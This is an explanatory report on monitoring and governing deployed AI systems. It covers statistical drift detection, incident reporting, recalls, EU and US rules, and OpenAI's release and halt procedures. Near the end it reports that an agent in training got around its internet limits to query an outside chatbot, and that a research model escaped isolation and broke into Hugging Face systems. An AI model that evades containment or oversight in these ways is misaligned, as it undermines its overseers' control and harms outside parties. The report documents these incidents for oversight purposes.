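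n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here *p₀* is 0.8 and *p₁* is 0.7. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, *z₁* is 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power), *z₂* is 0.842. The result is (0.658 + 0.386)² ÷ 0.01, or about 109 cases.

If 2% of patients have the condition, the hospital has to follow about 5,450 people to find 109 cases. At 500 patients a month, that takes 11 months. By then the weaker system would have missed about 11 more patients than if it had caught 80% of cases.

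A hospital can detect larger falls sooner, and would need only 29 cases, or about three months, to detect a drop to 60%. Detecting a fall within a small group takes much longer. If a tenth of the cases come from one ethnic group, a hospital would need about nine years to detect a fall to 70% in that group alone, so hospitals that use the same system have good reason to pool their results.

A test based on few cases gives little reassurance when it finds no significant fall. After three months, with about 30 cases, the test would miss a fall to 70% more than half the time.

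Dolin and colleagues distinguish a drop from a system's earlier performance from a failure to meet a fixed minimum. A system that caught 95% of cases in testing and now catches 85% has got worse, but it still meets a requirement of 80%. They also propose testing whether errors have shifted between groups. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95% for men and falls from 90% to 85% for women, and the groups are the same size, the average stays at 90%.

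### A control chart for missed cases

The 109-case calculation is for a single test. If staff repeat the test every month and act on the first bad result, they will get more false alarms than the 5% they planned for. Control charts, which factories have long used to spot faulty production, allow for constant checking. One type is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which other researchers have already used to track inputs to medical AI. For sensitivity, it can keep a running score *S* that changes with each true case:

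new S = max(0, old S + 3) if the system missed the case

new S = max(0, old S − 1) if the system caught it

The scores of 3 and 1 suit detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, because they roughly reflect how much more or less likely each result is at 70% than at 80%. At 80% sensitivity, *S* tends to fall by 0.2 per case (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1) and stays near zero. At 70%, it tends to rise by 0.2 per case.

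If the hospital investigates whenever *S* reaches 20, it can expect a false alarm about once every 555 true cases, or every four and a half years at ten cases a month. After a real fall to 70%, the chart would take on average about 70 cases, or seven months, to raise the alarm. A lower limit would detect the fall sooner but cause more false alarms.

More charts also mean more false alarms. If a hospital runs 20 independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, its chance of at least one false alarm in any given month is 64%. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control the errors of many tests together. A simpler precaution is to choose a few measures that would change someone's decision and name the person who has to respond to each.

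One alternative to this kind of testing is to let a model keep learning from new data, so that it adapts before anyone notices a problem. Dolin and colleagues object that such a model would need a steady supply of confirmed outcomes, could get worse without anyone noticing, and would keep changing while auditors examined it. Their own approach assumes that cases within each period are independent, which fails during an outbreak, and it doesn't cover generative models.

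### Late, missing and altered outcomes

All of these calculations count true cases, including the ones the system missed. Staff easily learn about flagged patients, but somebody has to look for missed cases among the rest. If the system has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2% of patients have the condition, about one in 220 unflagged patients is a missed case. Staff would have to check about 2,200 randomly chosen unflagged patients to find ten.

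Some outcomes are known only after a long delay. For example, a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default within a year has to wait a year for each result. It can use an earlier sign instead, such as a missed payment in the first three months, just as some health researchers use readmission within 30 days in place of 90. But the link between the early sign and the final outcome can change over time, so the bank still has to compare the two when the final results come in.

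An alert can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without treatment, and the system flags 80 of them. If staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of those cases, the records will show 40 cases among flagged patients and 20 among the rest. A monitoring chart would then show sensitivity falling from 80% to 67% (40 ÷ 60), even though the system still flags 80% of the patients at risk. More effective treatment would make the apparent decline larger. Retraining the model on these records could also lead it to rate patients with early signs of sepsis as low risk.

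Hospitals can reduce this bias by recording what staff did after each alert and asking clinicians who have not seen the score to judge whether treatment prevented the event. Withholding a small random share of alerts is more reliable, but it raises the same ethical problem as a silent trial.

### How many medical devices have a surveillance plan

Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release. The figure comes from a review of the public approval documents for 692 devices authorised up to 2023, which found 62 documents that contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. A company may have a plan without such a study, or may monitor its device without saying so in the public summary, so the true share with some kind of plan could be well above 9%.

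The figure is also out of date. By June 2026 the FDA had granted 1,614 authorisations for AI devices, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, so the review covers fewer than half of them. The nearest newer figure is for predetermined change control plans, which cover future updates and not surveillance as such. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 16.7% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had one.

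*From Bench to Bedside* quotes draft guidance from 2025 in which the FDA said manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". This is a recommendation, but companies must still report serious injuries and malfunctions.

### Complaints, appeals, staff reports and panels

A chart can only show what its designers chose to measure, so if nobody records employment gaps, no chart will show that a hiring tool rejects people who have them. The people affected may notice first, but few of them report it to the company. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants. If one in ten knows that software was involved, one in ten of those suspects a mistake, and one in five of those complains, the company receives two complaints. The two complaints that New York City received in about two years are therefore poor evidence that employers' hiring tools work well there.

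An appeal gives more information than a complaint because someone re-examines the decision. But people who appeal are not typical of everyone who was rejected. Suppose 200 of 10,000 rejected applicants appeal and 60 win. The company can't conclude that 30% of all rejections were wrong, or that only 60 were. To estimate the total number of errors, it could re-examine a random 200 of the 9,800 rejections that nobody appealed. If ten of those were wrong, it would estimate about 490 errors among the 9,800, with a plausible range of roughly 270 to 880. By that estimate, appeals would have found only about one in nine of the wrong decisions.

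Staff see the system every day and can describe problems that error rates don't measure, such as alerts that arrive after the patient has left. Deployers should make it easy to report a problem from the screen where it occurs, and protect staff who do. They can also count how often staff overrule the system, but a low rate can mean either that the advice is good or that nobody checks it. Staff may also follow bad advice, and are then unlikely to report it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which deliberately biased AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians an image-based explanation of the advice did not significantly protect them.

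Community panels can connect cases that look unrelated. A disability charity may hear from three clients who took the same online test and were rejected by different employers, while each employer has heard from only one of them or none. A standing panel that meets every few months could review anonymised complaints, suggest what to test next, and check whether the company fixed the problems the panel raised last time.

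### From a report to a confirmed fault

A report is a claim that something went wrong, and the company has to find out whether the system caused it. Suppose a woman who spent five years caring for a parent appeals against her rejection and blames the gap in her employment.

| Step | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Saves her application, the score, the model version and the recruiter's actions |
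| Judge the urgency | Asks whether other applicants are at risk now, and pauses automatic rejections if so |
| Reproduce the problem | Scores her application again with and without the gap |
| Look for a pattern | Repeats the comparison with many other applications |
| Find the cause | Checks the training data, the model, the threshold and how recruiters use the score |
| Measure the damage | Searches past decisions for other people the fault affected |
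| Correct and reply | Fixes and retests the tool, reopens wrong decisions, and tells her the result |

One comparison is weak evidence, especially with a language model that can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the company submits 50 pairs of applications that differ only in the gap. The tool scores the version without a gap higher in 20 pairs, the version with a gap higher in two, and both the same in the other 28. If gaps made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in 1,000, so the company can treat the fault as confirmed.

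Investigators should look for causes beyond the model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin trace a failure through five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the model's output, the staff's response to it, the resulting decision, and any harm. The hiring model might handle employment gaps correctly while a recruiter's own filter removes anyone without a current job. Retraining the model would not fix that. A correct output can also do harm, for example if a screening tool refers more patients than a clinic can see.

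If the company can't reproduce the problem, it should record the report as unresolved, not as false. The supplier may have updated the model since, or the fault may occur only with an unusual combination of inputs. A second report with the same details would reopen the case.

### Adverse event reports on AI medical devices

Medical devices have the longest record of formal reporting. US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. They normally have 30 days to report, or five if urgent action is needed to protect the public.

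Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. About 91% described malfunctions. Two were classified as deaths, but according to the text of both reports, the device was not to blame. Every report lacked the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 22% and 13% of reports on other devices.

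The reports were also concentrated in two types of product, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app, which accounted for 63% of them. The researchers write that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, but their own breakdown by product type shows that no four devices could have produced more than 82%. Either way, most AI devices have no reports. The two leading products may not be unusually dangerous, since their makers may report more diligently or have more customers. Turning these counts into rates would require knowing how often people use each device.

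The categories suit a broken pump better than a prediction model. Software may be running as designed even if it slowly becomes less accurate as a hospital's patients change, or has always worked badly for one ethnic group. A doctor who sees one missed diagnosis can't tell that the miss rate has doubled, so there may be no single event that anyone would think to report. Babic and colleagues conclude that the reporting system does not adequately measure the safety of AI devices.

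Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports on devices with machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described harm, 9% a disruption to care and 4% a near miss. It is often unclear whether the AI, the hardware or the user caused the problem.

### What recalls add

Recalls provide a partial check on the reports. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) by August 2024, with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. The researchers searched for earlier warnings in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries.

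| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reported in at least one database | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| No problem found in either | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

A reported problem is a warning sign, but a lack of reports is only weak evidence that a device is safe, because about half of the recalled devices had no matching report. Some problems may have gone unreported. The researchers also matched records by device and manufacturer names, which can miss some matches, and a company can find a fault in its own tests and recall a device before anyone complains.

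Problems with how people used the devices were the most frequently reported type, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices. Software problems affected 11 and output problems ten, and a device could have more than one type. An accuracy chart would not reveal most of the usage problems.

An earlier count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found adverse event reports for 5.2% of devices cleared up to July 2023 and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, since many only analyse images and never touch a patient, but their faults may also be harder to see. Recall figures will probably rise, because about 60% of all authorisations up to June 2026 had come since the start of 2023.

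### The EU's monitoring and reporting duties

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written monitoring plan. The Commission was originally supposed to set a compulsory template for the plan, but the EU's 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This will let providers fit the plan to their own organisation, but make it harder for authorities to compare plans.

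Article 73 covers serious incidents, meaning deaths or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

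| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. AI medical devices have their own reporting rules, so under Article 73 their providers report only breaches of fundamental rights.

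The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system. But an incident counts only if it has led to harm or a breach, so near misses do not qualify. The US rules for medical devices, by contrast, cover malfunctions that could cause injury if they happened again. Gradual changes in a system's behaviour are also unlikely to trigger a report. A hiring tool that begins to reject disabled applicants unfairly could be breaching their fundamental rights, but no reporting deadline applies until the provider learns of the pattern.

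The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, shows that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026. The postponement covers the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. Both articles therefore formally apply already, though they probably have little to apply to until the definition takes effect, in December 2027 at the earliest.

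The exemption for unchanged systems already on the market covers monitoring and incident reports as well as the technical requirements, so an older hiring tool sold to private employers could remain exempt from both articles indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. This duty does not depend on the definition of high risk. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

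### Monitoring general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and often no outcome that staff can check later. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) warns that averaging results across uses as different as planning lessons and writing software can misrepresent how the model behaves. The information needed for a more accurate assessment is spread across several organisations.

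| Data | Who holds it | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data: requests, replies and the tools the model used | The model's developer, or the company hosting it | What people ask for, and how often the model refuses or fails | What people did with the reply |
| Application data: decisions, corrections and outcomes in one product | The company that built the product, and its deployers | Whether the output changed a decision or hurt someone | The same fault in other companies' products |
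| Incident data: complaints, official reports and news | Regulators, public databases and journalists | Harms that nobody thought to measure | How common they are, and anything nobody reported |

If people run an open model on their own computers, its developer has no usage data at all.

A study in 16 Kenyan clinics, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarise, illustrates the difference between the first two kinds. Reviewers judged that a language model had given actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%). The clinics' records, unlike the model's replies, also showed that 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes, so staff had apparently kept many of the others out. In 118 visits the model's advice had fully dealt with an existing risk, which a count of harmful replies would also leave out.

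Outsiders see much less than the developer does. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a developer's staff can examine the model and its training, regulators and trusted auditors get partial or sometimes full access, and independent researchers and users can usually only send requests and read the replies. With only the replies, a researcher can show that a fault exists but can't tell how many people have encountered it.

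Sharing more data would help, but it would reduce people's privacy, because conversations with chatbots can include illnesses, debts and the names of relatives. Automatic filters reduce the number of conversations that staff have to read, but when a topic is rare, most of the messages they flag can be irrelevant. In the chatbot records that Yu and colleagues used, 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm. At that rate, a filter that caught 90% of such requests and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 450 relevant requests and nearly 10,000 irrelevant ones out of a million. Reviewers would read about 22 unrelated private messages for each relevant one.

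A developer can publish only totals, delete names before review, or discard conversations after a few weeks. But rare faults don't show up in totals, and an investigator can't reconstruct an incident from a conversation deleted before the complaint arrived. As a compromise, the developer could delete most conversations quickly and keep those that users report, with their consent. A model developer and an employer could also exchange the record of a single disputed decision without pooling all their records.

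To check for discrimination by comparing error rates between ethnic groups, a company needs data on ethnicity, which EU law tightly restricts. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases, and in 2026 the European Union extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. Using the data must be strictly necessary, so a deployer should first try to find the bias with less sensitive data.

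## The decision to release, pause or withdraw a system

Someone has to decide what to do about the findings from consultation, testing and monitoring. A company that confirms its hiring tool penalises employment gaps can fix the tool, restrict it or stop using it. The people who make that choice often want the project to succeed.

### From findings to a signed decision

An impact assessment is a written account of a system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and safeguards. The organisation completes it before the system goes into use and updates it afterwards. A reviewer who did not build the system comments on the assessment, and a named person accepts or rejects the remaining risk. For the hiring tool, the assessment might look like this.

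| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | In 50 pairs of applications, a gap lowered the score in 20 and raised it in two |
| Correction | After retraining, a gap lowers the score in one of 50 new pairs |
| Reviewer's comment | The retest covered only office jobs |
| Decision | Release for office vacancies only |
| Condition | A recruiter reads every application the tool would reject |
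| Who accepts the risk | The head of recruitment, by signature |
| Stopping rule | Pause the tool within a day if a gap lowers the score in five or more of 50 pairs in a monthly test |

The stopping rule needs a numerical threshold and a time limit, because managers can otherwise dismiss each bad month as an exception. It should also name someone who can order a pause without asking the project's managers, and specify what evidence would allow a restart.

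### Moved pass marks, dependent reviewers and sunk costs

A team can get around a pass mark by lowering it after a disappointing result, or by testing again until the system passes. Suppose a system must catch at least 80 of 100 cases to pass, but catches 75% on average. It has about a 15% chance of passing one test, and about a 55% chance of passing at least one of five. The record should therefore list every attempt.

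Accepting a result below the pass mark can be justified. The emergency team whose sepsis alert fell short of its 80% target had a reason for accepting the result, and it published both the target and the result. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, made its risk look smaller by changing a model's assumptions. Changes like the bank's would be harder to make if someone outside the project had to approve any change and the original pass mark stayed in the record.

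Reviewers may hesitate to criticise a project that their own director supports. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) recommend outside reviewers for this reason in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, but acknowledge that outsiders may not get the data they need. They tried their review method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the method. The early results were positive, but the trial did not compare outside reviewers with internal ones. An outside firm that hopes for repeat business also has a conflict of interest, so someone other than the project team should choose and pay it.

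Money already spent should not affect the decision, because stopping won't bring it back. Suppose a city has spent €500,000 on a model, needs another €200,000 to finish it, and now expects it to save €150,000. Finishing would lose a further €50,000, so the city should stop. If the city instead expected to save €300,000, it should finish the model, even though the project as a whole would lose €400,000.

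### Memorandum M-25-21

US federal agencies have to follow a process of this kind under memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent them on 3 April 2025. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Uses presumed to be high-impact include medical diagnosis, benefit decisions, fraud detection and the screening of job applicants. Agencies other than intelligence agencies must follow seven practices for these systems.

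| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, data, costs, effects on privacy and civil rights, reviewer's comments and risk acceptance |
| Ongoing monitoring | Test and review the system periodically, "where feasible" |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and act on it |
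| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight, with a fail-safe "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public submit feedback, "where appropriate" |

Agencies often buy systems without access to the code, model or data. They must still test these systems, for example by sending queries and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Querying is the stronger check, because the agency can keep the correct answers to itself. A vendor that runs the test could repeat it until the results look good, or train the system on the test data.

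The independent reviewer works for the agency but must not have helped develop the system. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the system's risks, but the memorandum gives the reviewer no power to block a release. It also encourages agencies to give that official's role to the person responsible for the system's results. That person understands the work and will probably be blamed for a failure, but also has a lot to gain from a launch.

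An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following the practice would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report new ones to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) considers this standard more permissive than the previous administration's, although the 2024 memorandum allowed waivers on the same two grounds.

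Pilots are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months. A pilot the size of Amsterdam's, with nearly 1,600 welfare applications, might qualify even though it could lead to real investigations.

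Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices for every high-impact use, and must safely discontinue any use that does not comply. They also need a plan for taking a poorly performing system out of use, but each agency decides how poorly a system must perform before it is withdrawn.

### From consultation to a feedback form

The White House's 2022 Blueprint recommended that developers seek out affected communities at every stage, but it was not binding. In 2024 OMB made part of this compulsory for federal agencies through *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as memorandum M-24-10. It required them to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about systems that could affect people's rights, and to report the risk of inequitable outcomes from those systems.

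M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10, requires agencies only to offer a way to submit feedback and to use that feedback in their decisions. The suggested methods include public hearings, watching people use the system, and a form headed "Tell Us About Your Experience". An agency could probably comply by collecting feedback through the form alone.

A comment form is useful only to people who know about the system. According to Langevin, M-24-10 required public notice in plain language and let people opt out of some uses, but M-25-21 dropped both requirements. Someone whose loan a model flags as fraudulent may therefore have a right to comment on the model without knowing it exists.

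### How agencies met the April 2026 deadline

According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about twice as many as the year before. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, or about 12% of that total. Another 110 fell into a category presumed to be high-impact, but the agencies decided these uses were not.

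For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. The table shows the clearest results from the agencies' answers and published inventories.

| Agency | Deployed high-impact uses | What the agency reported |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 | Filled in the compliance fields for all 90, and retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment |
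| State | 2 | Retired a third use, and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| NASA | 1 | Had not finished its independent review or monitoring protocols |
| Labor | 1 | Said it had no active uses that broke the rules |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 | Had not met every requirement, and relabelled a records system as not high-impact |
| Energy | None after relabelling | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses |

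The total is five withdrawals and three relabelled systems. There were probably more withdrawals, because Labor and NASA also said they had paused or removed noncompliant uses, without saying how many. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor posted an update.

Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it did not class the tool as high-impact.

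Relabelling can be correct. Energy's two systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which are unlikely to be the main basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But the agency that wants to use a system chooses its label, and the label determines whether the seven practices apply.

The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses by the deadline. In September its inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying them and was running an unlisted pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed.

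In August the federal government's personnel office said that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Under M-25-21, pre-employment screening is presumed to be high-impact only where the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. An agency can therefore argue that a recruiter makes the real decision, much as employers can under New York City's law.

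A completed compliance form does not show that a safeguard works. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

### Assessments in Canada and the EU

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment. From December 2027, Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A private employer that uses an AI hiring tool will not normally have to complete one.

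| | M-25-21 | Canada | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the organisation must consult | No particular group, though it must offer a way to give feedback where appropriate | Its lawyers, and at least one qualified expert for systems above the lowest risk level | Nobody, though the Act's preamble encourages involving affected groups |
| What it must publish | An inventory of uses, and summaries of waivers and of decisions that a listed use is not high-impact | The assessment's results, and the expert review or a summary of it | A summary of the findings in an EU database, for public bodies, with exceptions for areas such as policing |
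| What happens if the answer is bad | It must stop if it cannot reduce the risks properly | It faces more duties, and the highest-risk systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee | It reports the results to the authority, but does not need approval |

Article 27 does not automatically prohibit a system that receives a bad assessment, but another article requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

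Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making uses a questionnaire to score each system's risk and place it in one of four levels. Safeguards, including consulting outside stakeholders, earn separate points, and a department that earns at least 80% of these points has the system's risk score reduced by 15%. For example, a benefits system that scores 55% of the maximum risk is at level III. The reduction lowers its score to about 47%, which is level II, where the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. This gives departments a reason to consult, but the points for consultation could also contribute to applicants losing a human decision-maker.

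### Release reviews and halts at OpenAI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models largely design their own release procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers three stages: research, use by staff, and release to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

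| Stage | Main protections |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolation from the internet, and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Alignment (training the model to behave as intended), filters for dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring |
| Release to customers | Alignment, filters, and investigations of misuse afterwards |

Before staff can use a model outside an isolated environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Before public release, the company runs more safety tests and publishes the results for its frontier models. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

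Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, and can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

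OpenAI does not yet require a full safety case, the structured argument that some developers of driverless cars write. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback. The paper calls safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

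OpenAI can stop a model faster than it can review one. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the control system itself fails.

The time staff take to decide whether to stop a system also matters, because a faster switch saves little time if that decision takes hours. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise got around the limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

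Outsiders take part in testing and investigation. In July an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The security company CrowdStrike advised on OpenAI's investigation, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. OpenAI had also announced an advisory council of experienced cybersecurity practitioners in December 2025, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. In the release process that 日本時事新聞 describes, none of these groups has a vote, and members of the public whom a model might affect have no formal role.

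### Delay and proportionate duties

Reviews take time, and people can suffer while a useful system waits for approval. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House has told departments to cut any red tape that might slow the adoption of AI. The newspaper also describes a program the Department of Veterans Affairs is developing to predict whether a veteran is likely to attempt suicide. If the program works, delaying it by a few months could lead to preventable deaths.

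A review is worth the delay if it can be expected to prevent more harm than the delay causes. Suppose a hospital alert would prevent two deaths a month and a review would delay it by three months, leading to six deaths that the alert would have prevented. If the review has a 10% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people, it saves ten lives on average and is worth doing. If the fault would kill 20, the review saves only two lives on average, and the hospital should look for a quicker check, such as a small supervised pilot.

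Supporters of these procedures reply that duties should be proportionate to risk, and M-25-21 already adopts that principle. About 88% of the uses agencies reported are not labelled high-impact, so the seven practices do not apply to them. Agencies can also streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. The requirements were not a surprise either. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024. But Langevin warns that small agencies may lack the staff to meet the requirements, so even a proportionate duty can cause long delays there.

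Proportionate duties also depend on agencies correctly identifying which uses are high-impact. OMB could ask independent reviewers to recheck a random sample of the 110 uses that agencies decided were not high-impact. The agencies could keep using those systems during the review, so it would not delay anyone.
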